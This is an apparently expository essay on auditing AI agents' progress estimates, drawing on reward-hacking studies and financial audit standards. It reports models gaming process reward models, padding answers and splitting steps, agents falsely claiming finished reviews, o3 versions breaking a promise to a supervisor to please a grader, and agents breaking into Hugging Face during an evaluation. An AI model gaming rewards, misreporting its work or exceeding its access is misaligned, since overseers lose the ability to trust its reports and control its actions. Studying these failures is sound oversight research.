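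The out-of-date checker did no harm, although late in training it gave the two models only 0.619 and 0.458, far below their true scores. Training depended on comparisons between explanations, and the checker still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones. The language-model checker also did no harm in its single run, even though it had overrated the model's explanations at the start. The coarse checker did no harm in one run, but the result of the other was slightly worse than the limit set in advance for "harmless".

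### Over-generous and over-strict errors

To compare the faults, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each checker's selection error s, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They also recorded u, the share of training steps that provided any signal. In the original experiment, the loss of true score compared with exact training was roughly

damage ≈ βsu,

where β was 1.81 for checkers that overrated explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrated them. With s at 0.2 and u at 0.6, that is a loss of 0.22 for an over-generous checker and 0.09 for an over-strict one.

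The difference makes sense because the agent adapts to its scores. If a scorer overrates padding, the agent pads more, and the error affects more and more attempts. Underrating a useful method makes the agent use it less, so that error comes up less often. The agent loses the method but isn't rewarded for adopting a bad one.

The agent must also be able to make attempts that trigger the over-generous error. A model can always cite another feature, but if the scorer for the coating overrates an ingredient that the laboratory doesn't stock, no attempt will contain it and training will never reward it. A better agent may be able to trigger more errors. One weaker model lost only 0.017 under the sufficiency checker, but after more preliminary training raised its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, it lost 0.087.

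These results come from one narrow task and small models, and only part of the pattern was replicated. The sufficiency checker reduced the true score in all ten repeats, which used different software, models and settings, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and nobody has explained the difference. For the same selection error, the over-generous checkers again did more damage, by a factor of 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5). An overseer could reasonably use the direction of the effect as an argument for cautious marks, but should not use the coefficients.

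Other evidence on the direction is mixed. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on school mathematics, where rejecting correct answers at random did more harm than accepting wrong ones at random. The two findings may be compatible, because an agent can't learn to trigger an error that occurs at random. However, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) met the recall problem in a different setting in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They wanted to reward judge models for making the same criticisms as people. In a small test, recall agreed best with human labels, but they chose a measure that also counts precision, partly because recall tended to lead to reward hacking.

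Padding can also carry over to a new task and look like skill there. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the padding model on real access policies it had not seen. It cited nearly every feature, and its precision tied for the lowest of the models they tried. It still got the highest combined score, 0.779, although the differences were within the margin of error.

### Training against process reward models

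In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how easily PRMs, which score the steps of a solution rather than only its end, can be fooled. They used mathematics PRMs from two families. The Skywork models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, and the Qwen model looks for the first wrong step.

Rewording a solution hardly changed either score, which is desirable. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Qwen score by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered a Skywork score by only 0.15. A 100-token sequence found by a search also raised the smallest Skywork model's average score for flawed solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. The same attack had a much smaller effect on the larger Skywork model and the Qwen model.

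Tiwari and colleagues then used the small Skywork PRM and the Qwen PRM to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from AIME, a difficult school competition. With Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With Qwen, which had resisted the deliberate attack, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no wrong step.

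Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, to find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording lowered it by 0.169 to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. The other 57% can't have reflected much real improvement either, since almost all the answers were still wrong.

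The experiment was a harsh test of the process reward models (PRMs), because a model this small can solve almost no AIME problems and so had little chance of raising its reward by solving them. Rahman and colleagues used a stronger model, with 7 billion parameters, and 17,000 problems of mixed difficulty. Their PRMs write out a judgement of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. The model still learned several ways to get reward that its solutions did not merit.

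When the final verdict was the only reward, the model learned to attach an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The PRM judged the attached problem and gave full marks. Two of the three reward models tested gave the maximum reward within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero. The third failed the same way at about step 400. In the coating project, the agent could similarly append the file of an earlier, successful coating to its report.

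Rahman and colleagues stopped this by accepting only one answer per solution, with nothing after it. They then tried adding credit for individual steps:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps ÷ all steps) + 0.6 × verdict.

The model began to split easy steps into smaller ones. A problem it had solved in 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later. If both solutions contain the same two wrong steps, the share of correct steps rises from 89% (17/19) to 95% (37/39). When a different formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into one step. An overseer who rewards milestones would have the same problem if the agent could decide what counts as one.

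Models can also exploit a reward for agreement between attempts. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded answers that matched the majority of 16 attempts, the model improved for about 150 steps and then learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

A flawed scorer can still be useful once its worst errors are fixed. With the restriction on answers, a model trained with the best PRM averaged 47.4% accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 43.9% for one trained on the true answers. But Rahman and colleagues could see the exploits because they had an answer key, whereas the overseer of the coating would have seen only the rising reward.

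### Reports of work that was not done

An agent can also raise its score by misreporting what it did. *MCAIR* (2026) defines the basic case as an unfaithful final report, which says that the agent completed the task when it did not. An honest report of failure is faithful.

Reports can mislead less directly. The rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* separates invented results, such as those of a test that never ran, from summaries that announce success but omit an error the agent had seen. An agent may also mislead without writing a false sentence. In a test from *Why do models task game*, an agent has to make a chart program faster without spoiling the picture, and it cheats if it marks the work ready for review before achieving both.

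*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how often this happens when nothing prevents the agent from doing the work. Twelve models received five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs, and had to report what they had covered. All the files for a job fit into the model's working memory at once. A file counted as read if the agent, or another agent it delegated to, saw at least one line unique to that file.

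Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. The reports on those 774 runs divided as follows:

| What the report did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

About 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and more capable models did not do clearly better. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate, they read more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

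The false claims hid defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the rest.

These rates probably overstate the problem for work in general. Smyth and colleagues tested only five jobs, which they designed to require thoroughness, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. Developers have also released newer models since. But other studies have found false reports too. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), false claims of success accounted for 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks with personal apps, among agents that explicitly signal completion. Researchers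 could check these claims against the apps' databases. Smyth and colleagues also cite Tang and colleagues' analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the misaligned episodes.

Developers acknowledge the problem in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a measure of false completion claims. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model can pass on other agents' claims without checking them. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

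Training may be part of the cause. A grader that sees only the final report may rate an honest account of a gap below a confident claim that everything is done. Smyth and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reduced such claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Yet 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in Smyth and colleagues' test.

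A second model judging an agent's work may not catch a false claim of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that model judges treated confident language as evidence of success in one set of tasks. In another set, they treated long, complicated sequences of actions as evidence of success. If such a judge supplies the training reward, false reports give the agent another way to get more reward than its work deserves.

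### Siding with the grader

The agents described so far didn't need to know how their scorers work, because training finds the scorers' errors by trial and error. A model that has learned to consider what its grader will reward could exploit a new error the first time it meets one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in versions of o3 that OpenAI saved during a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training.

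A model that tries to please its grader usually behaves just like one that tries to do what its developer wants, because the grader rewards what the developer wants. To distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents with the roles reversed. They then gave both copies a programming task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but needs that tool to finish.

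| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version often stated its choice explicitly in its written reasoning. Its 87% rate was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so it may already have been acting as if the grader rewarded completion. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

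Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 programming tests, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. A separate comparison used a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests. Its average shift toward the grader's supposed preferences was 86 percentage points, up from 33, although the documents never mentioned those cheats.

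The o3 results come from a single training run of a 2025 model. The tasks were mostly short, and OpenAI applies safety training before it releases a model. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Still, of the training experiments here, this one used the model closest to those people use, and it did not involve mathematics.

### From short tasks to month-long projects

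An agent trained on long projects has fewer chances to find a scoring error. Fifty coating projects provide fifty attempts in twelve weeks, compared with 272,000 in one pass of Rahman and colleagues' training. If only one attempt in 10,000 would trigger an error in the coating scorer, the agent may never find it. A developer who trains the agent in a simulator to get more attempts loses this protection.

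An agent could instead bring habits to long-running work from the short tasks that made up most of its training. This is plausible because the padding model and the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b both carried what they had learned into tasks they had not trained on. However, none of these studies followed an agent through months of work.

It is also unclear whether false reports become more common as work gets harder. Smyth and colleagues point to METR's finding that models cheated more on its hardest tasks, and reason that harder work takes more effort to do but is still easy to claim as done. But *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found more false success on easier tasks, where agents announced completion after barely looking.

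After twelve weeks of work, the overseer has more to check and more reason to rely on the agent's summary. The overseer can still compare a claim that the agent inspected all forty panels with the record of what it opened. But if the agent has learned to design coatings that score well but rust in the sun, the overseer will find only honest work in that record.

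## Auditing a valuation

An agent's record can be complete and honest even though the valuation based on it is far too high, so someone has to test the valuation itself. Financial auditors do this every year for figures that nobody can look up. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing listed companies. Under its standard on estimates, *AS 2501*, an auditor can examine the process that produced a figure, make an independent estimate, look at events after the valuation date, or combine these approaches.

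An overseer can audit an agent's marks in the same way. But audits work partly because the auditor is a different person from whoever made the estimate, and an overseer who uses models to check models can't assume the checker is similarly separate from the model it checks.

### Examining the process

An auditor who examines the process looks at the company's method, data and assumptions, and concentrates on the significant assumptions. These include assumptions that greatly affect the result when changed slightly, that the company could easily bias, that rely on inputs outsiders can't observe, or that depend on what the company intends to do. The auditor must judge them both individually and together. If the company has changed its method, the auditor must find out why.

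For the coating, a reviewer could start by working out how the agent reached its week-12 mark of 70. Suppose the agent multiplied three chances: 90% that the coating sticks to the steel, 85% that the resin survives ten summers of sunlight, and 92% that the factory can apply it at the right thickness. The product is about 70%. Lowering the sunlight figure to 60% would cut the mark to 50, so the reviewer should spend most of the time checking that figure.

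When an assumption depends on the company's own plans, the auditor also checks the company's record of carrying out earlier plans and whether it has the money to carry out this one. Agents' marks often depend on plans too. If the mark of 70 assumes that the agent will run a second weathering test, and the agent skipped that test in three of its last four projects, the reviewer shouldn't give credit for the test yet.

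This kind of audit fails if the agent supplies the inputs. A reviewer can recompute every figure in a folder the agent assembled and never learn that six of the forty panels are missing. For the same reason, auditors of a company must test whether its data are complete as well as accurate, or test the controls that should ensure both. The overseer can ask the laboratory for its list of panels and compare it with the folder.

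An audit also fails if the reviewer only confirms that the agent followed a procedure. A checklist might include whether the agent tested how much its valuation depends on the sunlight assumption. An agent that varied the figure only from 84% to 86% would satisfy that item, but the reviewer would learn nothing from so narrow a test.

### Making an independent estimate

An auditor can also make a new estimate and compare it with the company's. Any data, assumptions or methods borrowed from the company need the same testing as in a review of the process. If the auditor's estimate is a range, it must include only reasonable outcomes. When the company's figure falls outside the range, the misstatement is the distance to the nearer end. If the range for the coating were 45 to 60, a mark of 70 would be 10 points too high, but the same mark would pass if the range were 30 to 80, as would almost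 any other mark the agent might choose.

The obvious danger in auditing an agent is using a checker built on the same model. Suppose the agent overlooks fatal sunlight damage in 20% of projects. If the checker also has a 20% miss rate but its mistakes are independent of the agent's, the damage goes undetected in 4% of projects. If it shares the agent's training and misses 90% of the flaws the agent missed, that figure is 18%.

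Agreement between several checkers deserves the same caution. When several pricing services give an auditor similar prices for an asset, the auditor can look less closely at how each service got its figure only if the same or a very similar asset has traded recently, the services routinely price assets of that type, and the prices generally rest on observable inputs. Three language models that all give a new resin a 70% chance of lasting ten years meet none of these conditions.

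Houlihan Lokey (2026), a firm that values private loans, points out that two managers can value the same loan quite differently on the same day without either being wrong. One may have received audited accounts two weeks earlier, while the other is still using an old estimate by the borrower's management. So if a checker puts the coating at 50 and the agent puts it at 70, the overseer should first find out whether they had the same evidence.

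Banks routinely check traders' valuations through a process called independent price verification. Traders may set the daily valuations, but the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, requires a unit independent of the trading desk to verify prices or model inputs at least monthly. At both JPMorgan and Credit Suisse, the independent checkers noticed discrepancies but let the traders' valuations stand.

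For agents, a separate team could pick a few marks at random each month and remeasure their inputs, for example by repeating the salt-spray tests. If the team asked the agent to explain each discrepancy and accepted any fluent answer, it would fail as the banks' checkers did. It would also fail if the agent had prepared the panels for the repeat test.

### Looking at later events

Suppose a company values a loan at $10 million on 31 December, and the borrower goes bankrupt in February. The valuation was too high if the borrower was already insolvent in December, but it may have been reasonable if the borrower's only warehouse burned down in January. For this reason, under AS 2501, auditors can use later events as evidence only to the extent that they reflect conditions on the valuation date. The more time has passed, the more likely conditions are to have changed.

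The same question applies to the mark of 60 in week 8, since the panels peeled in week 9. The mark is a forecast, and a correct forecast of 60 can include a 20% chance of peeling. The peeling counts against the mark only if someone could have foreseen it. For example, the mark should have been lower if photographs from week 7 already show blisters along the edges. If nothing in the evidence pointed to a problem, the overseer may just have been unlucky.

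An agent can defeat this check by controlling which later events reach the reviewer, or when. For example, it can avoid bad news at the week-12 review, without lying, by waiting until afterwards to open the humidity cabinet. The overseer can prevent this by fixing the dates of the readings in advance and getting the results directly from the laboratory.

### Comparing past marks with outcomes

A forecaster can be judged much better on a batch of outcomes than on a single event. According to the PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources*, auditors must review a company's estimates for bias because managers may override the ordinary controls. An earlier text of the PCAOB's fraud standard explains that fraudulent reporting often relies on deliberately misstated estimates. As part of the review, auditors look back at the previous year's significant estimates to see whether management's judgements leaned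 in one direction. ISA 540, the international standard on auditing estimates, requires a similar look back, but states that its purpose is not to condemn judgements that were appropriate given the information available at the time.

Suppose 20 coating projects have reached their outcomes, and each stood at 65 when the overseer last marked it. If the marks were right, about 20 × 0.65 = 13 should have succeeded, but only 9 did. The standard deviation of the count is

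√(20 × 0.65 × 0.35) ≈ 2.13,

so the shortfall of 4 is about 1.9 standard deviations. Correct marks would produce nine or fewer successes about 5% of the time.

The overseer has reason to suspect the marks but can't be sure. A 95% interval for the real success rate runs from about 26% to 66%, which just includes 65%. Both figures also assume that the projects are independent. If the correlation between any two outcomes were 0.1, the variance would be 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large. The standard deviation would then be 3.6, and the shortfall would be only 1.1 standard deviations.

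Twenty projects are also too few to expose inflation reliably. Suppose every project is marked at 65% but the real chance of success is 45%. If the marks were correct, eight or fewer projects would succeed about 2% of the time. An overseer who raised the alarm only at eight or fewer successes would miss the inflation in 59% of reviews. With 80 independent projects, a 45% chance of success would produce 36 successes on average instead of the 52 expected from the marks, a shortfall of about 3.8 standard deviations.

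In the meantime, the overseer can adjust new marks partway. The formula that combined a critic's opinion with continuations works here too. If the overseer trusts the original 65 as much as 20 projects' worth of results, the new estimate is

(20 × 65 + 20 × 45)/40 = 55.

To separate bad judgement from bad luck, the overseer needs the evidence as it stood on the marking date, in a copy that the agent can't edit. A second reviewer can then mark that evidence without knowing the outcomes. If the second reviewer also arrives at 65, the evidence may have been misleading. A suitable reviewer may be hard to find, because a language model trained after the coatings failed may have read about the failures.

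Forecasters call marks calibrated when projects marked at 65 succeed about 65% of the time, and likewise for every other mark. But calibrated marks can still be useless. If half of the coatings have a 90% chance of success and half have a 30% chance, an overseer who gives every coating 60 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones to fund. These uniform marks get a worse Brier score, averaging 0.24 compared with 0.15 for marks of 90 and 30 on the right coatings (lower is better).

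### Why early results may mislead

The projects that resolve first may not resemble the rest. Suppose 100 coatings are meant to last ten years, all are correctly marked at 65, and the 35 that fail do so at an even rate of 3.5 a year. A coating can fail at any time but can succeed only by lasting the full ten years. After four years the overseer would therefore know 14 outcomes, all of them failures, and the success rate among resolved projects would be zero even though every mark was right.

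Early results can also make an agent look better than it is. If some customers need only two years of protection, their projects resolve early and are probably easier, so an agent could do well on them even if its ten-year designs were poor. The 20 resolved projects could be skewed in either direction, and the four missing successes may be due as much to timing as to the marks.

Dropped projects add further uncertainty. Suppose ten more coatings stood at 65 when the manufacturer dropped them. The overall success rate would be 19 out of 30 (63%) if all ten would have succeeded, and 9 out of 30 (30%) if all ten would have failed. The resolved projects alone can't narrow that range.

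The overseer can avoid the worst distortions by choosing projects for review based on when they were marked, regardless of when they resolved, and by reporting how many remain open. If each mark comes with a forecast of when failures should occur, the overseer doesn't have to wait ten years. In the example with 100 coatings, 14 should have failed by year four. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.14 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5, so 22 failures would be 2.3 standard deviations above the forecast. That gap would be visible six years before the first success can arrive.

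### Fund valuations and the SEC's 2026 statement

American funds value their assets much more often than auditors examine them. The SEC regulates these valuations through Rule 2a-5, which it adopted in December 2020. According to the SEC's *Good Faith Determinations of Fair Value*, a fund that holds assets without market quotations must manage the risks in its valuations, choose and apply suitable methods, and periodically check whether they are appropriate and accurate.

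The fund's board may delegate this work to a "valuation designee". The designee is the fund's investment adviser, if it has one, according to the rule's text in FindLaw's *Fair value determination and readily available market quotations*. The adviser also picks the investments and may earn more when their values rise. The law firm Goodwin (2021) describes two safeguards. The adviser must keep valuation reasonably separate from portfolio management, and must notify the board in writing within five business days of learning about anything that materially affects a value.

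An overseer could likewise have one team and model design the coating and a different team and model value it, and could require reports of peeling panels within five days instead of at the next milestone. Separating the teams would be a weak check if both used copies of the same model, or if the valuation team saw only what the design team sent it.

A rule about process can also turn into a formality. The Investment Company Institute (2026), the funds' trade association, describes Rule 2a-5 as process-oriented and as largely codifying existing practice. Alvarez & Marsal's *SEC’s Private Markets Roundtable* (2026) lists stale valuations and boards that simply accept advisers' assumptions among the concerns at an SEC roundtable on private markets. Even independent approval can become routine. BDO's *SEC Enforcement* describes an adviser that kept applying its pre-pandemic pricing formula in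 spring 2020, although an independent agent had to approve its loan sales.

On 28 September 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, and its director of investment management, Brian Daly, issued a staff statement on valuing private assets. It created no new duties. WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Statement Highlights Valuation and Disclosure Expectations for Private Credit* (2026) interprets it as a signal that funds must be ready to show that they have a valuation process and why it produces reasonable results. The statement stresses regularly comparing model results with market evidence, such as sales of comparable loans. According to Eastmoney's *私募信贷赎回压力加剧 美SEC发文敦促机构严查资产估值* (2026), the officials urged auditors to challenge managers' judgements, reconsider old assumptions when markets come under stress, and stay sceptical because fair values are susceptible to management bias.

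The statement covers a growing market. Registered funds held about $270 billion of private credit by December 2025, up from $170 billion five years earlier. Some of these funds set their own share prices from the valuations, so new investors may pay too much if those valuations are too high (Hunter, 2026, *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets*). Two days after the statement, the SEC proposed letting advisers charge performance fees to more investors and funds, which could tie more advisers' pay to the same valuations.

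The staff also highlighted payment-in-kind interest, which a borrower pays by adding it to the debt. The fund records income but receives no cash. An agent does something similar if it takes credit in week 6 for a weathering test it has postponed until week 10.

Applied to agents, the statement would require whoever sets the marks to show that the process has correctly separated good coatings from bad ones in the past. Showing that every project went through five review stages would not be enough. Such evidence is hard to provide for a new kind of resin with no comparable cases, and a reviewer may then settle for confirming that the five stages took place.

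### How well audits work

Auditors find estimates difficult to test. According to Compliance Week, the PCAOB created AS 2501 because its inspectors frequently criticized how major firms audited estimates. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB’s Latest ‘Audit Focus’ Explores Challenges of Auditing Accounting Estimates* (May 2025) reported that inspectors were still finding deficiencies, such as auditors failing to identify the significant assumptions. These findings don't give a failure rate for audits in general, because inspectors choose many audits for their risk. A poor audit also doesn't prove that the company's figure was wrong.

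Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) interviewed experienced auditors for *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* to find out what goes wrong. The auditors tended to verify management's numbers piece by piece and did too little to judge whether the whole estimate made sense. They could miss conflicts between an estimate and what they had learned elsewhere in the same audit. A reviewer of the coating would make this mistake by confirming every figure in the salt-spray report without noticing that the laboratory's invoices include no sunlight test.

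The same researchers, with Young, tested a partial remedy in *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates* (2015). Auditors prompted to think more deliberatively were better at recognising an unreasonable estimate. A similar prompt might help a model that reviews marks, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

Some estimates are too uncertain for even an excellent audit to settle. Auditors plan their work around materiality, the size of error that would matter to someone relying on the accounts. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit. Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012), in *Extreme Estimation Uncertainty in Fair Value Estimates*, showed that the uncertainty in some reported values is many times larger than materiality. For example, a bank with a pre-tax profit of $200 million might set materiality at $10 million. If it holds $4 billion of Level 3 assets, a 1% change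 in their value is $40 million. An auditor can judge whether the bank's assumptions are reasonable, but can't establish that the total is right to within $10 million.

An error in the coating's mark matters if it would change the manufacturer's decision. Suppose the manufacturer will build a production line if the mark is at least 60, and competent reviewers could defend anything from 45 to 75. Approving the agent's mark of 70 would then give the manufacturer false confidence. A more useful audit would report the whole range and identify the test most likely to narrow it.

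The evidence on how much investors trust Level 3 values is mixed. Researchers measure this trust by estimating how much an additional dollar of reported assets at each level adds to a company's market value. *Value Relevance of FAS No. 157 Fair Value Hierarchy Information* (Song, Thomas and Yi, 2010) found that a Level 3 dollar added less to market value than a Level 1 or Level 2 dollar at banks in 2008, although the difference was smaller at banks with stronger corporate governance. *Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Lawrence, Siriviriyakul and Sloan, 2016) found that investors in closed-end funds valued the three levels similarly.

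The different settings may explain much of the conflict. The banks were in a financial crisis, and their share prices also depended on many assets not recorded at fair value, whereas the funds recorded most of their assets at fair value. Neither study measures accuracy directly, since investors can trust a mark that later proves wrong. The governance result modestly supports independent checks, but better-governed banks may also have differed in other ways.

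### A proposal for auditing agents

In August 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed a system of checks for agents in training, with some features of a court. The design is untested, and Millidge calls it speculative.

Under the proposal, the agent first gets a right of appeal. According to Millidge, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation had an impossible task, because the files they needed were missing, and no way to object. The appeal would let an agent stop and submit evidence that the task is impossible or the scorer is broken. In the coating project, it might show that the laboratory has no lamp that can simulate sunlight. A judge could form a preliminary view before reading the appeal, so that persuasive writing has less influence. The judge could also pass hard cases to more capable judges and finally to a person.

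Each appeal includes the agent's estimate of the appeal's chance of success, and a Brier score determines the reward for that estimate. If an agent believes its appeal has a 20% chance, reporting 20% gives an expected penalty of 0.16, while reporting 90% gives 0.65, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating. It might still avoid the penalty by never appealing, so the system would sometimes force it to write an appeal at a random moment. If the agent then gave a high chance of success, it would lose reward for not having appealed on its own.

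When the agent finishes the work, a verifier examines it while the agent separately writes a confession describing any cheating. The agent also gives the probability that a higher-level verifier will uphold the confession and the probability that the first verifier found the same problem. If the agent expects the confession to be upheld but thinks the first verifier missed the problem, the overseer learns about a specific weakness in that verifier. The reward for confessing must stay separate from the reward for the work, or the agent could learn to cheat so that it has something to confess.

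The higher-level verifier investigates when the confession and the first verifier's report disagree. When neither mentions a problem, the system usually accepts the work but selects a few cases at random for an expensive audit. Because selection is random, the agent can't know which work will be audited, but a small sample misses many false reports. If 5 of 50 coating reports are false and the overseer audits 5 at random, the chance of catching at least one is 42%, assuming the audit never errs. Raising that chance to 90% takes 18 audits.

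Millidge acknowledges several weaknesses. The design relies on the higher-level verifier, which can also be wrong. Training the agent to predict what the first verifier will miss may teach it where to cheat. The probabilities are also calibrated only to the judgements of other parts of the system. If the judge upholds 60% of groundless but well-written appeals, an agent that submits one does best to predict a 60% chance of success, and it will get a good Brier score even though the judge is wrong to uphold them.

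The proposal also allows a verdict of "unresolved", in which case the developer may do better not to train on the attempt. In week 12, this would be the honest verdict on most coatings. Appeals, confessions and audits could still show whether the agent hid a failed test, but not how much rust there will be in year ten.

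## Checking valuations when no outcome will come

Even when no outcome is available, an overseer can check whether an agent's valuations behave as correct ones would and whether they contradict one another. These checks can expose bad valuations but can't confirm good ones, because valuations can be consistent and still be wrong.

### Testing for drift

Correct marks form a martingale, so across many projects they shouldn't rise or fall on average. Suppose fifty coating projects start at 20 and average 35 at week 12, with a standard deviation of 25 in the changes. The standard error of the average change is 25/√50 ≈ 3.5 points, so the 15-point rise is about 4.2 standard errors. If the marks were correct and the projects independent, a rise that large would almost never happen by chance.

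But if the changes in any two projects had a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average would be 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large, and the drift would be only 1.7 standard errors. A single piece of good news about a shared resin could then explain it. The test also doesn't show which marks are wrong, since the week-12 marks may be too high or the starting marks too low. If the overseer starts a second batch at 35 and it still climbs to 50, low starting marks become a less convincing explanation.

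An average can also hide errors that cancel out, as when high marks keep rising and low marks keep falling. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for this by fitting a line to many changes in belief:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error.

The slope β₁ is zero for correct beliefs. Language models reasoned about future events, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper, while a separate model judged how strongly the reasoning favoured each answer. The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 setups in which a model reasoned step by step on its own, so reasoning tended to strengthen the models' initial beliefs. On questions about future events, setups with larger slopes produced less accurate forecasts.

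Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found the opposite error in five newer models, which overreacted to each new batch of results when choosing laboratory experiments. The two findings are compatible because the models in the earlier study were mostly reasoning without new data.

Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the slope test. Nobody can read a model's beliefs exactly, and a reading that is too high by chance will usually come before a lower one. The belief then seems to reverse even if the model is rational. If V is the variance of the true beliefs and σ² the variance of the reading errors, a rational model's slope is −σ²/(V + σ²) instead of zero. With standard deviations of 20 points for the beliefs and 10 for the errors, that is −100/500, or −0.2. The remedy is to bring in the reading before the current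 one, because its error is unrelated to the next change:

β₁ = Cov(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁),

where bₜ is the reading at time t. Errors of this kind push the uncorrected slope down, so they can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

A person who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a test. Write πₜ for the believed chance of success at time t, as a number between 0 and 1. Then

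movement: m = Σ(πₜ₊₁ − πₜ)²

uncertainty: uₜ = πₜ(1 − πₜ)

uncertainty reduction: r = u at the start − u at the end.

For correct beliefs, m and r have the same expected value. Over a single step, m − r equals (2πₜ − 1)(πₜ − πₜ₊₁), which averages zero if nobody can predict which way the belief will move.

For example, the coating's mark was 60 in week 8, when there was a 20% chance that the panels would peel and the mark would fall to 10. If they didn't peel, the mark should have risen to 72.5.

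| | Panels peel (20%) | Panels don't peel (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mark | 10 | 72.5 | 60 |
| Movement | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.0625 |
| Uncertainty reduction | 0.150 | 0.041 | 0.0625 |

An overseer who lowered the mark after peeling but otherwise left it at 60 would average 0.05 of movement and only 0.03 of uncertainty reduction. Over enough projects, the gap between the two averages would reveal the mistake.

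The coating's marks of 20, 35, 60 and 70 have a movement of 0.095 while uncertainty rises from 0.16 to 0.21, but correct marks can produce this pattern by chance in a single project. The overseer therefore averages m − r over many steps and projects and divides the average by its standard error. Augenblick and Rabin suggest relying on this calculation only when the total movement is at least 3. Fifty projects that each moved as much as the coating would have a total movement of 4.75.

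They applied the test to more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. On Betfair, a large betting exchange, the two quantities were nearly equal after the researchers removed very brief price changes.

Reading errors also distort this test, adding 2σ² to the movement at each step. An error of 10 points adds 0.02, as much as never raising the mark after a good week. The overseer can estimate the error by having the judge mark the same record several times, and then subtract its effect.

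The test works with probabilities because they always lie between 0 and 1. If the marks are amounts of money, a small chance of an enormous profit or loss can justify even huge swings. The expected movement then equals the expected fall in variance, so the overseer would have to record a variance with every mark. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) develops a related test for forecasts that give a whole distribution, such as one for the number of years before rust appears. That test uses only the revisions to the forecast.

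### Wrong marks that pass

An agent that marks every coating at 60 every week passes both tests, even if every coating is going to fail, because its marks have no drift, no movement and no reduction in uncertainty. The overseer can catch this particular agent by giving it two copies of a project record, one with photographs of peeling panels added, and checking whether the marks differ.

Marks that change can also pass without containing any information about the coating. Suppose the agent tosses a coin and moves the mark from 60 to either 50 or 70. The average stays at 60, and the movement of 0.01 equals the fall in average uncertainty, from 0.24 to 0.23, so the marks pass. Marks from a simulator that leaves out sunlight can pass too, because they may respond correctly to every result the simulator produces.

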